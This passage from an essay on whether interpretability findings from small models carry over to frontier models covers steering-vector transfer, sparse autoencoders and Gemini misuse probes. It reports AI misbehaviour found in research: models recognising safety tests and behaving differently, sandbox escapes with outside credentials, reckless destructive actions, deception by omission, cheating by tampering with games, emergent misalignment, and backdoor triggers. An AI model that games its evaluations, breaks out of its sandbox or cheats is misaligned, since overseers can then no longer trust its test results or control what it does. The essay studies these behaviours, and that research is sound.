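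The researchers also didn't examine how Chinchilla determines the correct answer, and they studied only six subjects in which it did well. Two of the components that pushed the output most strongly towards the correct letter had a much smaller effect overall, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Their methods carried over to a model about 600 times the size of the smallest GPT-2, but produced an incomplete explanation. This is a serious limitation for safety, since a monitor has to work on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones.

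However, a size limit might only have delayed the discovery. Lieberum and colleagues thought the skill appeared late because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the skill is hard for a network to learn. Newer small models seem to have acquired it. Shao and colleagues found circuits for simple multiple-choice questions in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Safety researchers who wait for a behaviour to appear in small models may therefore get to study it eventually, but only after people have been using larger models that show it for some time.

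### Moving a steering vector from one model to another

A steering vector from a small model won't normally fit a large one, because the large model uses more numbers to represent each token. Even when two models represent the same idea, they use different coordinates for it. Researchers can often translate between them by running the same text through both models and fitting a map of the form

h(large) ≈ A×h(small) + b

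where h is a list of activations, A is a matrix and b is a fixed shift. To translate a steering vector v, they use only A. A steering vector represents a difference between two states, and the shift cancels when they subtract one state from the other. The new vector is A×v.

*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) had already described moving a related kind of steering from one GPT-2 model to others with up to 6 billion parameters. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) found that they could fit the map A without running any text through the models. They fitted it to the vectors that each model uses to turn its final activations into predictions, for 100,000 tokens. They then moved vectors for seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.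 In most cases, the translated vector changed the larger model's answers in much the same way as one made for it. Vectors for reducing toxic text also worked when moved between the GPT-2 models.

Gemma 2 was an exception, because its different sizes didn't arrange their tokens in similar ways. Lee and colleagues couldn't explain this without knowing how Google had trained them. Translation between Gemma models is still possible. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between the models' activations instead, and used a vector from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to make a 9-billion-parameter one talk about dogs. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used translated vectors to try to change the language in which the larger Gemma model replied. This worked well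 for some languages and poorly for others.

In 2025, Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues tested a more obviously safety-relevant use on model organisms that misbehaved whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. A vector from a 500-million-parameter Qwen model suppressed the misbehaviour in that model, and translated versions did the same in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to below 5%, within two percentage points of the result from a vector made for each model. These figures come from *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), which Oozeer co-authored and which proposes making AI companies release small versions of their frontier models.

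The proposal describes other research less precisely. Upadhyay and colleagues say that Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters arrange their tokens in almost identical ways. Lee and colleagues found this similarity in the vectors that produce predictions, but in the larger models they did not find it in the vectors that represent the input. The proposal also cites a study that trained GPT-4 on a weaker model's answers. That study tested whether a weak model can supervise a strong one, not whether knowledge of one model's internals applies to another.

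The "large" models in these 2025 experiments had at most 9 billion parameters, and many were smaller than models that interpretability researchers call small in other contexts. The results show that translation often works between neighbouring sizes, but they do not show that it works for frontier models.

Very little seems to carry over between sizes without a map. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on lists of numbers generated by a Qwen2.5 model that preferred cats. In a copy of the same base model, which started from the same weights, the rate of cat-related answers rose from 2% to about 68%. In four Qwen2.5 models of other sizes, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

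### Translated vectors in much larger models

Two studies from late 2026 used models with well over 9 billion parameters, one for safety and the other for efficiency. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied models that can operate software tools, which sometimes refuse a harmful request in words but carry it out anyway. They found a direction associated with these unsafe actions in a small model's activations, translated it to a larger model using only harmless examples, and subtracted it from the larger model's activations.

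The intervention reduced unsafe actions by about 8 percentage points in a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model and 35 points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The models' performance on ordinary tool tasks changed by less than 3 points. A third pair of models, from the Qwen family, made no unsafe calls in the examples used to tune the intervention, so there was nothing to reduce. Other AI systems that assessed the same Llama outputs put the reduction between 12 and 39 points, and no human checked them.

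*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) does something similar to make models cheaper to run. Reasoning models write out their working and often stop to check it, even when the check changes nothing. Vitenko used the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make a vector that encourages continuing instead of checking, then translated the vector for three larger models in the family. The table compares results on 400 mathematics questions with results on harder competition problems.

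| Parameters | Text saved, ordinary questions | Change in accuracy (points) | Text saved, competition problems | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8 billion | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30 billion | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235 billion | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The vector still worked in a model almost 140 times the size of the original. Random vectors sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the saving came from the vector itself. Vectors that Vitenko had made directly from the 8- and 30-billion-parameter models with a standard technique saved about 26%, less than the transferred vector.

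This is a modest capability gain. A developer wants shorter answers on hard problems too, but on those the vector removed some checks that the model probably needed. On easy questions, telling the smallest model to be concise shortened its answers nearly as much as the vector did. The largest model tested has only about a twelfth as many parameters as Kimi K3. But the experiment shows that a small model can provide something immediately useful to a developer of much larger ones.

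Vitenko also tested whether a tool for reading the small model's activations would work on the larger models, and found it harder to transfer than a method for changing a model. The tool describes an activation in words and then reconstructs it from the description. On ordinary text, it captured 63% of the variation in the small model's activations, but only 33% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 39% for the 30-billion-parameter one. The descriptions were mostly about the text that both models were reading, and contained very little about what the larger model would do differently.

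### Representations that change with scale

Small models can also mislead researchers about how large ones represent things. In 2022 Tim Dettmers and colleagues described outlier features, a few positions in a model's activations with far larger values than the rest. In the models they studied, these outliers spread to every layer at around 6.7 billion parameters. Companies round a model's numbers to save memory, and because of the outliers, rounding that was harmless in smaller models ruined larger ones. Researchers who studied only small models would have missed the cause. Later work suggested that training choices can prevent the outliers, so size isn't the whole explanation.

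How models represent truth matters for safety. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed Llama models simple true and false statements and looked for a direction in the models' internal activations that separated the two. The direction was clearer in larger models, where it also separated true from false statements on other subjects. Smaller models were more likely to group statements by superficial features. A researcher who built a lie detector on a small model might therefore wrongly conclude that the approach doesn't work.

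### Sparse autoencoders, from toy networks to GPT-4

Sparse autoencoders show how a method can grow out of toy models, and also what can go wrong when it does. They began as an answer to superposition. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic built a toy network to study how a model might store more features than it has neurons. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, restate it as

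h = W×x
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ×h + b)

Here x is a list of features, W compresses them into a shorter list h, and the second line estimates the original features from h. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one of Olah and colleagues' versions, the network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers, which it can do fairly well if each feature is rarely active.

Such a network can represent five features with two numbers by arranging the features like the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with a strength of 1, its neighbours also seem to be active, with a strength of cos 72°, or about 0.31. Setting b to −0.31 returns the neighbours to zero and leaves the active feature at 0.69. But if two features that aren't neighbours are active together, both come out as zero and the inactive feature between them comes out as 0.31, so the network recovers the wrong feature. Superposition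 therefore works only if such combinations are rare.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It takes a model's activations x and computes

f = σ(x×W₁ + b₁)
x̂ = f×W₂ + b₂

where f is a much longer list of features, σ sets most of them to zero, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x. Researchers train it to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. In October 2023 Anthropic applied one to a transformer with a single layer, and turned its 512 neurons into about 4,000 features. Many were easy to label, such as one for Hebrew text.

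Autoencoders had worked on a one-layer model, but it wasn't obvious that they would work on a large commercial one. About eight months later, in May 2024, Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and others were related to deception, bias or dangerous information. When the researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 soon afterwards.

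The autoencoders didn't capture everything, though. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the compute. In early 2025, AxBench, a comparison of ways to detect and steer concepts in Gemma 2 models, found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple alternatives, including prompting. Around the same time, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than autoencoders did. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority but didn't abandon them, and released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

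When two layers store features in superposition, the weights between them include accidental connections, which Olah and colleagues call interference weights. They saw signs of these early on in the one-layer transformer and reproduced them in toy networks. They suspect that interference may be the main obstacle to explaining how a whole model works, though they present this view as preliminary. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, too many to test one by one, and Anthropic fears it will eventually need billions of features. Work on small models hasn't yet produced a solution that is practical at full size.

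Nobody knows whether superposition decreases or increases with scale. Upadhyay and colleagues write that larger models gradually give each feature its own direction. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), researchers suspect the opposite, because larger models may store many more features. The toy network can't settle this because its designers decide how many features it has to store, whereas a larger language model can learn new ones to use the extra capacity.

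Small models can at least reduce the compute needed to train autoencoders for larger ones. Chen and colleagues translated an autoencoder from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to one with 160 million, then trained it further. They reached the same accuracy with 30% to 50% less compute. Without the extra training, the translated autoencoders were much worse than ones made for the larger model. One reason is that larger models usually represent each token with more numbers. The smallest GPT-2 uses 768 and the next size up uses 1,024, so an autoencoder translated from the first can only detect features within a 768-dimensional slice of the second. It misses anything the larger model represents outside that slice, which might include the new abilities that safety researchers worry about most.

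### Whether safety findings transfer better than capability findings

These experiments don't show that safety findings transfer better than capability findings. Bonás and colleagues' vector made larger models safer and Vitenko's made larger models cheaper, but both relied on essentially the same kind of map, and the mathematics is the same whether a vector reduces harm or cost.

For steering within one model family, the shares of safety benefit (a) and capability harm (b) in the value model may both be fairly high. If so, a restriction would do little damage to this research but also prevent little spillover. For maps of particular circuits, both shares are probably low, because neither a safety team nor an engineer can do much with a list of attention heads from another model.

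The difference between changing a model and reading it may matter more. Vitenko's vector transferred much better than the tool for describing activations. A developer who wants shorter answers needs only the vector, while a safety researcher often wants to know what a model is planning. If reading tools generally transfer worse than steering vectors, a could be lower than b for much of the research that safety teams care about. But this is one result from one family of models, and Bonás and colleagues showed that safety researchers can use steering too.

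Safety results are hard to check here too. Vitenko could count tokens and mark answers to mathematics questions, but Bonás and colleagues had to rely on AI judges, whose estimates of the improvement differed by a factor of three. Researchers can also compare only behaviours that both models show. These experiments would miss a form of deception that appears only in frontier models, so the published results may make safety transfer look better than it is.

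Researchers could compare a and b directly by taking a set of safety findings and a set of capability findings from the same small model, testing both in the same larger models, and calculating what share of each effect remains. This would be moderately expensive by an AI company's standards. None of the studies described here did this, and possibly no published study has.

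## What interpretability on frontier models has shown that small models could not

The transfer experiments could only compare behaviours that the small and the large model both showed. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some of the most serious dangers might not appear in small models at all, and that safety researchers therefore have to work on frontier systems. It calls this a major reason for the company's existence.

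### The 2023 argument for frontier access

The company expected that many of its worst concerns might arise only in systems with nearly human-level abilities. It also pointed out that some safety methods, such as having models debate each other, only work with large models. Researchers need to see how a method's effects change with scale. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from the large models themselves.

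Anthropic admitted that safety research that needs frontier models involves a difficult trade-off. The research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic added that the access customers get to a model isn't enough for interpretability, so it had to develop its own models.

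Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells frontier models. It also had little interpretability evidence for the conclusion in March 2023, when its main successes on language models, including induction heads, came from small ones. But researchers can test the argument. If it is right, they should find things inside frontier models that matter for safety and that small models don't have.

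### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The model almost never misbehaved, but it often wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Anthropic worried that it might also recognise tests without mentioning it, in which case it might behave worse in real use.

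Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the company's public report on the model's abilities and safety, describes how its researchers looked for this inside the model. They believed it was the first such examination of a frontier model before release. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. The features that strengthened most on the misbehaviour tests included ones for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. Hardly anything changed on ordinary documents.

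They also exaggerated the difference between the two versions. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the researchers replaced the final model's scores with

final + α × (final − earlier)

The parameter α sets how much the changes since the earlier version are exaggerated. When α is 0, the result is the final model, and when α is 1, every change counts double. Researchers made the same comparison with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The exaggerated model stated more often, and sooner, that it was in a test. In one case it did so where the ordinary model had not, which suggests that the ordinary model already contained some of the same information.

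The most informative experiment suppressed this recognition. The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to it and steered the model away from each in turn. Ten of the directions were autoencoder features. The other four were differences between the activations for two short texts, such as a statement that a scenario was real and a statement that it was fictional.

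| Test | Model said it was a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

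Steering away from ten randomly chosen features with the same strength reduced talk of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions in the first test. So the misbehaviour wasn't simply a result of disturbing the model's activations. But Sonnet 4.5 still behaved better than its predecessor, even when steered with the most effective direction. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained some of the model's improvement on some tests, but not all of it.

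The evidence has weaknesses. Steering may have damaged the model's reasoning as well as its recognition of tests. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which was unusual even for a model that misbehaves. The directions may also have mixed ideas about testing with ideas about right and wrong. In 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, the strength of the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The researchers also found no evidence that the model was trying to fool anyone. They suspected that noticing a test reminded it of its principles.

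Still, the result meant that Anthropic could no longer assume from a score of zero misaligned actions that the model would behave equally well with real customers. Anthropic called for more realistic tests and recommended that developers examine every frontier model's internals before release.

### What the later system cards added

Anthropic has since repeated this kind of work. It monitored features in Claude Opus 4.5 to investigate cases in which the model had deceived people by omission. In April 2026 it examined Claude Mythos Preview for signs that the model was reasoning about how a grader would score it, including during training, without this appearing in its output. Anthropic treated this separately from the model's awareness of being in a safety test.

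The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. According to Anthropic, analysis of the model's internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Someone who saw only the actions couldn't have told whether the model had misunderstood its limits or was ignoring them, and a developer would probably want to fix those two faults differently.

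Models now recognise tests more often. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 at the end of June, it reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected behaviour only modestly. The problem was more visible by November, when Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

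Mythos 5.2 also did much better on a test of whether models stay inside a restricted computing environment. It used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The published percentages don't show how much of that improvement depends on the model suspecting that it is being tested. Anthropic could try to measure this by suppressing the suspicion, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, but outsiders can't.

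It is harder to show that this work has changed decisions about releasing models. By September 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recently disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, not to anything its researchers had found inside a model.

### Whether small models recognise tests too

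Anthropic didn't repeat the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on a small model, but other researchers have looked for the same signal. In 2025 Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues trained probes to distinguish test prompts from real ones in 15 open-weight models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. The signal became clearer fairly steadily as the models got bigger. Small models therefore contain some of the information, which is expected because test questions often look artificial. But a probe can find information that a model never uses, so this result doesn't show that recognising a test changes what a small model does, which was the worry about Sonnet 4.5.

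Some behaviour seems to need a very capable model. Gerson and Aditya, working in a training programme run by Neel Nanda, had models play a large version of tic-tac-toe against a very strong opponent. A win earned 10 points and a loss took away 1. The models could spend points on a hint or cheat by tampering with the game. As the researchers charged more points for hints, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro bought fewer and cheated more. When a hint took 11 points, which made winning with one no better than losing, they almost never bought one.

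Less capable models didn't weigh the costs in this way. The smaller o3-mini and OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models often bought a hint even when it was worthless. The larger gpt-oss model isn't small, so researchers limited to open-weight models of any size could have missed the cost-weighing behaviour. The result is preliminary, with only 20 games at each price, and a newer open-weight model might behave differently.

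However, Gerson and Aditya couldn't look inside any of the three models that did weigh costs, so they had to replay games from different points to see which earlier actions made cheating more likely. They found that o3 cheated more after it had tried to read its opponent's code, even though the attempt always failed and revealed nothing. They couldn't say why. For outside researchers, the main drawback of studying closed frontier models is that they can see the most relevant behaviour but lose most of the tools that might explain it.

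### Probes that failed on long prompts

Google DeepMind's work on its Gemini models shows how a method that looks good in ordinary experiments can fail in a real product. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They wanted a cheap alternative to having a second language model read every prompt, which could double the cost of running the service.

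They recorded the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through the network and trained small classifiers on about 3,200 examples. The simplest classifier gives each token a score and takes the average:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations for the n tokens of the prompt, and w is a list of weights that the probe learns. This works fairly well on short prompts. But Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and a harmful request may be a tiny part of what a user sends. Suppose that 100 tokens of a prompt are harmful and score 10 each, and the rest score 0. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is 1. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is about 0.001, so the probe misses the attack.

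Using the highest score instead of the average can avoid this problem, but it makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm about 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues found both kinds of failure. Attention probes, which appear in the table below, learn which tokens to give more weight.

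| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe using only the highest scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Best average over any ten tokens in a row | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
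| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

They chose the design in the fourth row for further work. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. This prevents harmless text from masking a short harmful passage and makes one odd token less likely to trigger an alarm. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The researchers got the best results by running the probe on every prompt and using Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the roughly 8% for which the probe's result was uncertain.

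The probes are still far from reliable. The chosen design missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised and 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation. Even so, the findings helped Google put probes into the public version of Gemini.

A researcher who had worked only on a small model would probably have picked the wrong probe design. Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using standard datasets of short texts on subjects such as ethics and news. The attention probe did as well as any other there, scoring about 0.98 out of 1, but in Gemini the same kind of probe missed almost nine out of ten long attacks.

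The difference probably has more to do with the prompts than with the size of the model. Gemma 2 accepts only about 8,000 tokens, so nobody could have given it a prompt of 900,000, but some newer open models accept far longer prompts. Google DeepMind made its long prompts by surrounding requests with public computer code, not by collecting customer traffic, and an outside group could do the same with an open model if it thought to. Google DeepMind had the advantage of a product to protect, so it knew what a detector would have to handle. It also knew how much false alarms matter when nearly every user is harmless, and in measuring error it counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

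A better way to average a probe's scores doesn't help anyone train a stronger model, so moving this project to a small model would lose some of the benefit and prevent almost no harm.

### Nanda's case for studying today's models

Neel Nanda, whose clock-arithmetic study was once the standard example of low-risk interpretability, co-authored the Gemini paper. In his 2025 talk on his team's change of direction, he used the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as an example of useful interpretability. He stressed that it had only just become possible, because a year earlier models didn't show this sort of behaviour in a form that researchers could study.

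He also took a lesson from his team's work on sparse autoencoders, which occupied most of 2024. The team first measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, but he felt he learned little from improving that number. The team made more progress once it asked what people could do with the autoencoders. They were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler tools beat them when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

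Nanda now recommends starting from a goal that would help make very advanced AI safe, such as stopping future models from believing they are being tested. Researchers can't yet check whether they have reached such a goal, so he suggests using a measurable task on current models as a proxy. He still encourages researchers to follow their curiosity, but his team tries to check after about two weeks whether the work has produced anything that passes an objective test. This approach requires models that can do the task, and he thinks many more questions have become testable as models have improved.

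Nanda may have undersold the older research. In the talk he credited the Sonnet 4.5 result to a simple subtraction between two prompts and said that attempts at near-complete reverse engineering had been useless for it. But according to the system card, some of the strongest effects came from suppressing the autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content, which the researchers had found by comparing versions of the model without deciding in advance what to look for. Nanda's own team had found autoencoders useful for this kind of open-ended search. Studying the behaviour required a frontier model, but autoencoders grew out of work on toy networks, which no restriction would forbid.

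### What small model organisms can reproduce

Supporters of small models can reply that researchers don't have to wait for a dangerous behaviour to appear, because they can train a small model to show it, known as a model organism. Anthropic proposed this in the same 2023 essay that argued for frontier access. It wanted to train traits such as deception into models too weak to be dangerous, then measure how the traits changed with model size to anticipate problems in larger models. Anthropic said it did not plan to run such experiments on models capable of serious harm. It chose small models because the experiment itself could be hazardous, which is a separate concern from capability spillover.

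The strongest example so far is emergent misalignment, which is broadly bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in early 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. An open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave such answers only about 5% of the time.

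A few months later, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, including Nanda, found that bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports worked better than the code as training data. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and remained almost entirely coherent. The smallest, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, though many more of its answers made no sense.

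They could also cause the behaviour with a very small change. In a 14-billion-parameter model, it was enough to alter one matrix of weights, W, to

W′ = W + b aᵀ

where a and b are single lists of numbers that the training adjusts. The altered matrix detects one pattern in its input, a, and responds by adding one direction, b, to its output. That makes the cause much easier to find than if training had changed billions of weights, and a university group can afford the experiment.

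Researchers have only partly settled whether the mechanism matches the one in larger models. Soligo and colleagues found a direction in the 14-billion-parameter model's activations that accounted for much of the misbehaviour. Removing it also improved the behaviour of versions trained on other kinds of bad advice. At about the same time, OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and found several features that controlled the behaviour. The most important, which OpenAI called a "toxic persona" feature, responded to text by morally dubious characters. Both results suggest that narrow training strengthens a general trait that the model already has.

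But the two teams used different methods, and neither traced the mechanism in the half-billion-parameter model. Its 8% result could reflect a weak form of the same process, or something simpler. For example, a model with little ability might pick up the tone of bad advice and apply it everywhere. Researchers would have to show that the corresponding direction in the small model has the same function before relying on that model as a guide to GPT-4o.

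The order of events is also a problem for a small-models rule. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment in one of the most capable models of its time, where the effect was strong, and only then learned how to produce it with little compute. Small models were most useful after that discovery, when researchers knew what to reproduce. Someone who had tried the original recipe on small models first might have seen a few strange answers and not investigated further.

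Model organisms do have one advantage over frontier systems, which is that researchers know the right answer. Tim Hua and colleagues, again including Nanda, used this in 2025 to check the method behind the Sonnet 4.5 result. They trained an open-weight model with 49 billion parameters to write code in a particular style whenever it believed it was in a test. They then steered it with a vector made from the model before this training, and it behaved as it would in real use. Anthropic couldn't check its own experiment this way, because nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved if it had believed each scenario was real. But even this model organism was too large for a 30-billion-parameter limit, and the researchers had to teach it a behaviour that Sonnet 4.5 had developed without anyone intending it.

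### Very large models with open weights

Researchers outside the companies can now avoid some of these compromises by studying very large open-weight models. Goodfire released sparse autoencoders for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in January 2025. In February 2026 it described infrastructure for collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model.

Interpretability research on a trillion-parameter model takes a lot of storage and memory. Kimi K2, an open-weight model of that size, represents each token with 7,168 numbers at each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per number, the activations for a billion tokens take up about 14 terabytes for one layer and almost 900 terabytes for all of them. The smallest GPT-2 needs about 1.5 terabytes for one layer and 18 for the whole model. The weights of a trillion-parameter model also take up at least a terabyte at one byte each, which is more than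 eight 80-gigabyte graphics cards can hold.

Collecting activations doesn't in itself reveal anything about safety, because they are only the raw material for probes and autoencoders. But it does mean that researchers no longer have to work at the company that built a model to access its internals, as Anthropic had good reason to assume they did in 2023. An outside group with enough money could now look for signs of test recognition in a model a few months behind the frontier, and other groups could check the result on the same weights.

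This route gives up most of the protection that supporters of a restriction want. Developers can use a finding about a trillion-parameter model with less adaptation than one about GPT-2, so the restriction would likely prevent less of the capability harm. That may not matter much if the findings are mainly tools such as probes for misuse. But if they explain how a strong model reasons or stores knowledge, developers everywhere could apply them to a system they already have.

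Anthropic's comparison for Sonnet 4.5 also needed copies of the model from different stages of training. EleutherAI published such copies for Pythia, but developers of very large open-weight models usually release little more than the finished version. Anthropic could look for problems before customers had access to Sonnet 4.5, whereas outsiders can normally examine an open-weight model only once anyone can download it. If they then find a dangerous trait, the developer can't recall the copies already downloaded.

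## What researchers study in practice and what rules they have set

Researchers outside the AI companies can now download trillion-parameter models, but most published interpretability work has used much weaker ones. Many researchers could therefore follow a rule against studying frontier models without changing what they do.

### Two surveys of published research

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, took 184 papers from a review of interpretability research. For each paper, they noted the largest open-weight model studied and its score on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which random guessing scores 25%. When a model had no recorded score, they estimated one from similar models. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, although better open models were available.

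Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute the reliance on weak models partly to cost and engineering. A well-equipped university group can study a model with 70 billion parameters. One with 530 billion needs about a terabyte of graphics-card memory just to run, so researchers have to split it across several machines and design their experiment around the split. To reduce the reliance on weak models, the team built a service that keeps large open models running and lets many researchers experiment remotely on the same copy. The team therefore had some interest in showing that the gap was wide, but its count is simple enough that this probably didn't matter much. The age of the count is a bigger weakness, because the papers it covers predate the trillion-parameter open models.

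In 2026 a LessWrong contributor tested more broadly whether safety research depends on frontier models. The sample was 521 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of technical AI safety. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how much the central result of each depended on advanced AI, taking into account the models the researchers had used and the best model available at the time.

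Work that needed no AI model, such as a mathematical proof, scored 1, and experiments that succeeded on weaker models scored 2. A score of 3 meant that stronger models had materially improved the work, but weaker ones were enough to establish the main result. A 4 meant that the result required a frontier model, as with OpenAI's work on training o1 to reason about safety rules before answering. The classifier couldn't score 44 contributions, which left 477.

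| Dependence on stronger models | All 477 contributions | 96 highly cited contributions |
|---|---|---|
| None, or weaker models were enough (1 or 2) | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped (3) | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Required a frontier model (4) | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Interpretability research depended less on strong models than safety research as a whole did. Of the 104 interpretability contributions, about 90 (86.5%) scored 1 or 2, meaning they neither needed stronger models nor materially benefited from them. In research on evaluating models, by contrast, 62.5% of contributions scored 3.

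The scores are rough. The author checked ten by hand and agreed with the classifier on five. The other five differed by one level, and none involved a 4. The classifier had given the higher score in four of them, so it may have overstated how much researchers gained from stronger models. The author also had the classifier rescore 100 contributions using differently worded instructions. The share scoring 4 ranged from 0% to 5%, so the finding that few results require a frontier model looks fairly secure.

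Correcting for how researchers choose their questions is harder. A group with access only to Pythia won't publish a paper on how a frontier model recognises safety tests, so its work will score low whatever it might have discovered with better access. The survey also couldn't include unpublished work inside AI companies, where researchers are most likely to need frontier models. A score of 2 shows only that researchers could establish their result on a weaker model. They may not have tested whether it holds for a frontier model, so the survey doesn't estimate *a*, the share of the safety benefit that transfers.

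The highly cited work gives some reason to think that access to frontier models matters. Seven of the 13 contributions that required a frontier model were highly cited, although highly cited work made up only about a fifth of the sample. Frontier companies had contributed to 36.3% of all the work with a known affiliation but to 52.0% of the highly cited work. Citations are a poor measure of importance, and a well-known company may attract them more easily. Still, the difference is too large to ignore when using the 2.7% figure to argue that safety researchers would lose almost nothing by giving up frontier models.

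### What a voluntary rule would change

Neither survey measured compliance with any of the four restrictions. A model behind the frontier can still have 70 billion parameters, which would break a 30-billion limit. But both surveys suggest that a large share of public interpretability research already comes close to what supporters of a restriction want, mostly because weak models are cheap and available. A voluntary rule would change little for these researchers and prevent little capability spillover, since they weren't studying frontier models.

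The rule would affect staff at the AI companies more, who examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 and built the probes for Gemini. They can study a frontier model before its release and use what they learn in the next one. But their employers are the least likely to adopt the rule, and Anthropic has argued for working on frontier systems. If only university groups and non-profits adopted it, companies could still use the findings those groups publish, and would be the only ones left doing interpretability research on the strongest models.

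A voluntary rule might matter more in future, as large models become easier to study. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire described a study of individual neurons in models as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. From a preliminary check of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron responses had one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes Cammarata's argument that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Cammarata also thinks he and others misread the evidence for superposition in early networks. For example, one neuron in an image network seemed to respond to both cats and cars, but he now believes it detects a V shape.

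Mowshowitz considers the work solid but thinks Cammarata overstated some of its implications. Interpretability researchers were less excited about it than other people. But if Cammarata is right, restricting researchers to small models would sometimes make their work harder as well as less relevant to frontier models.

### Rules about publication

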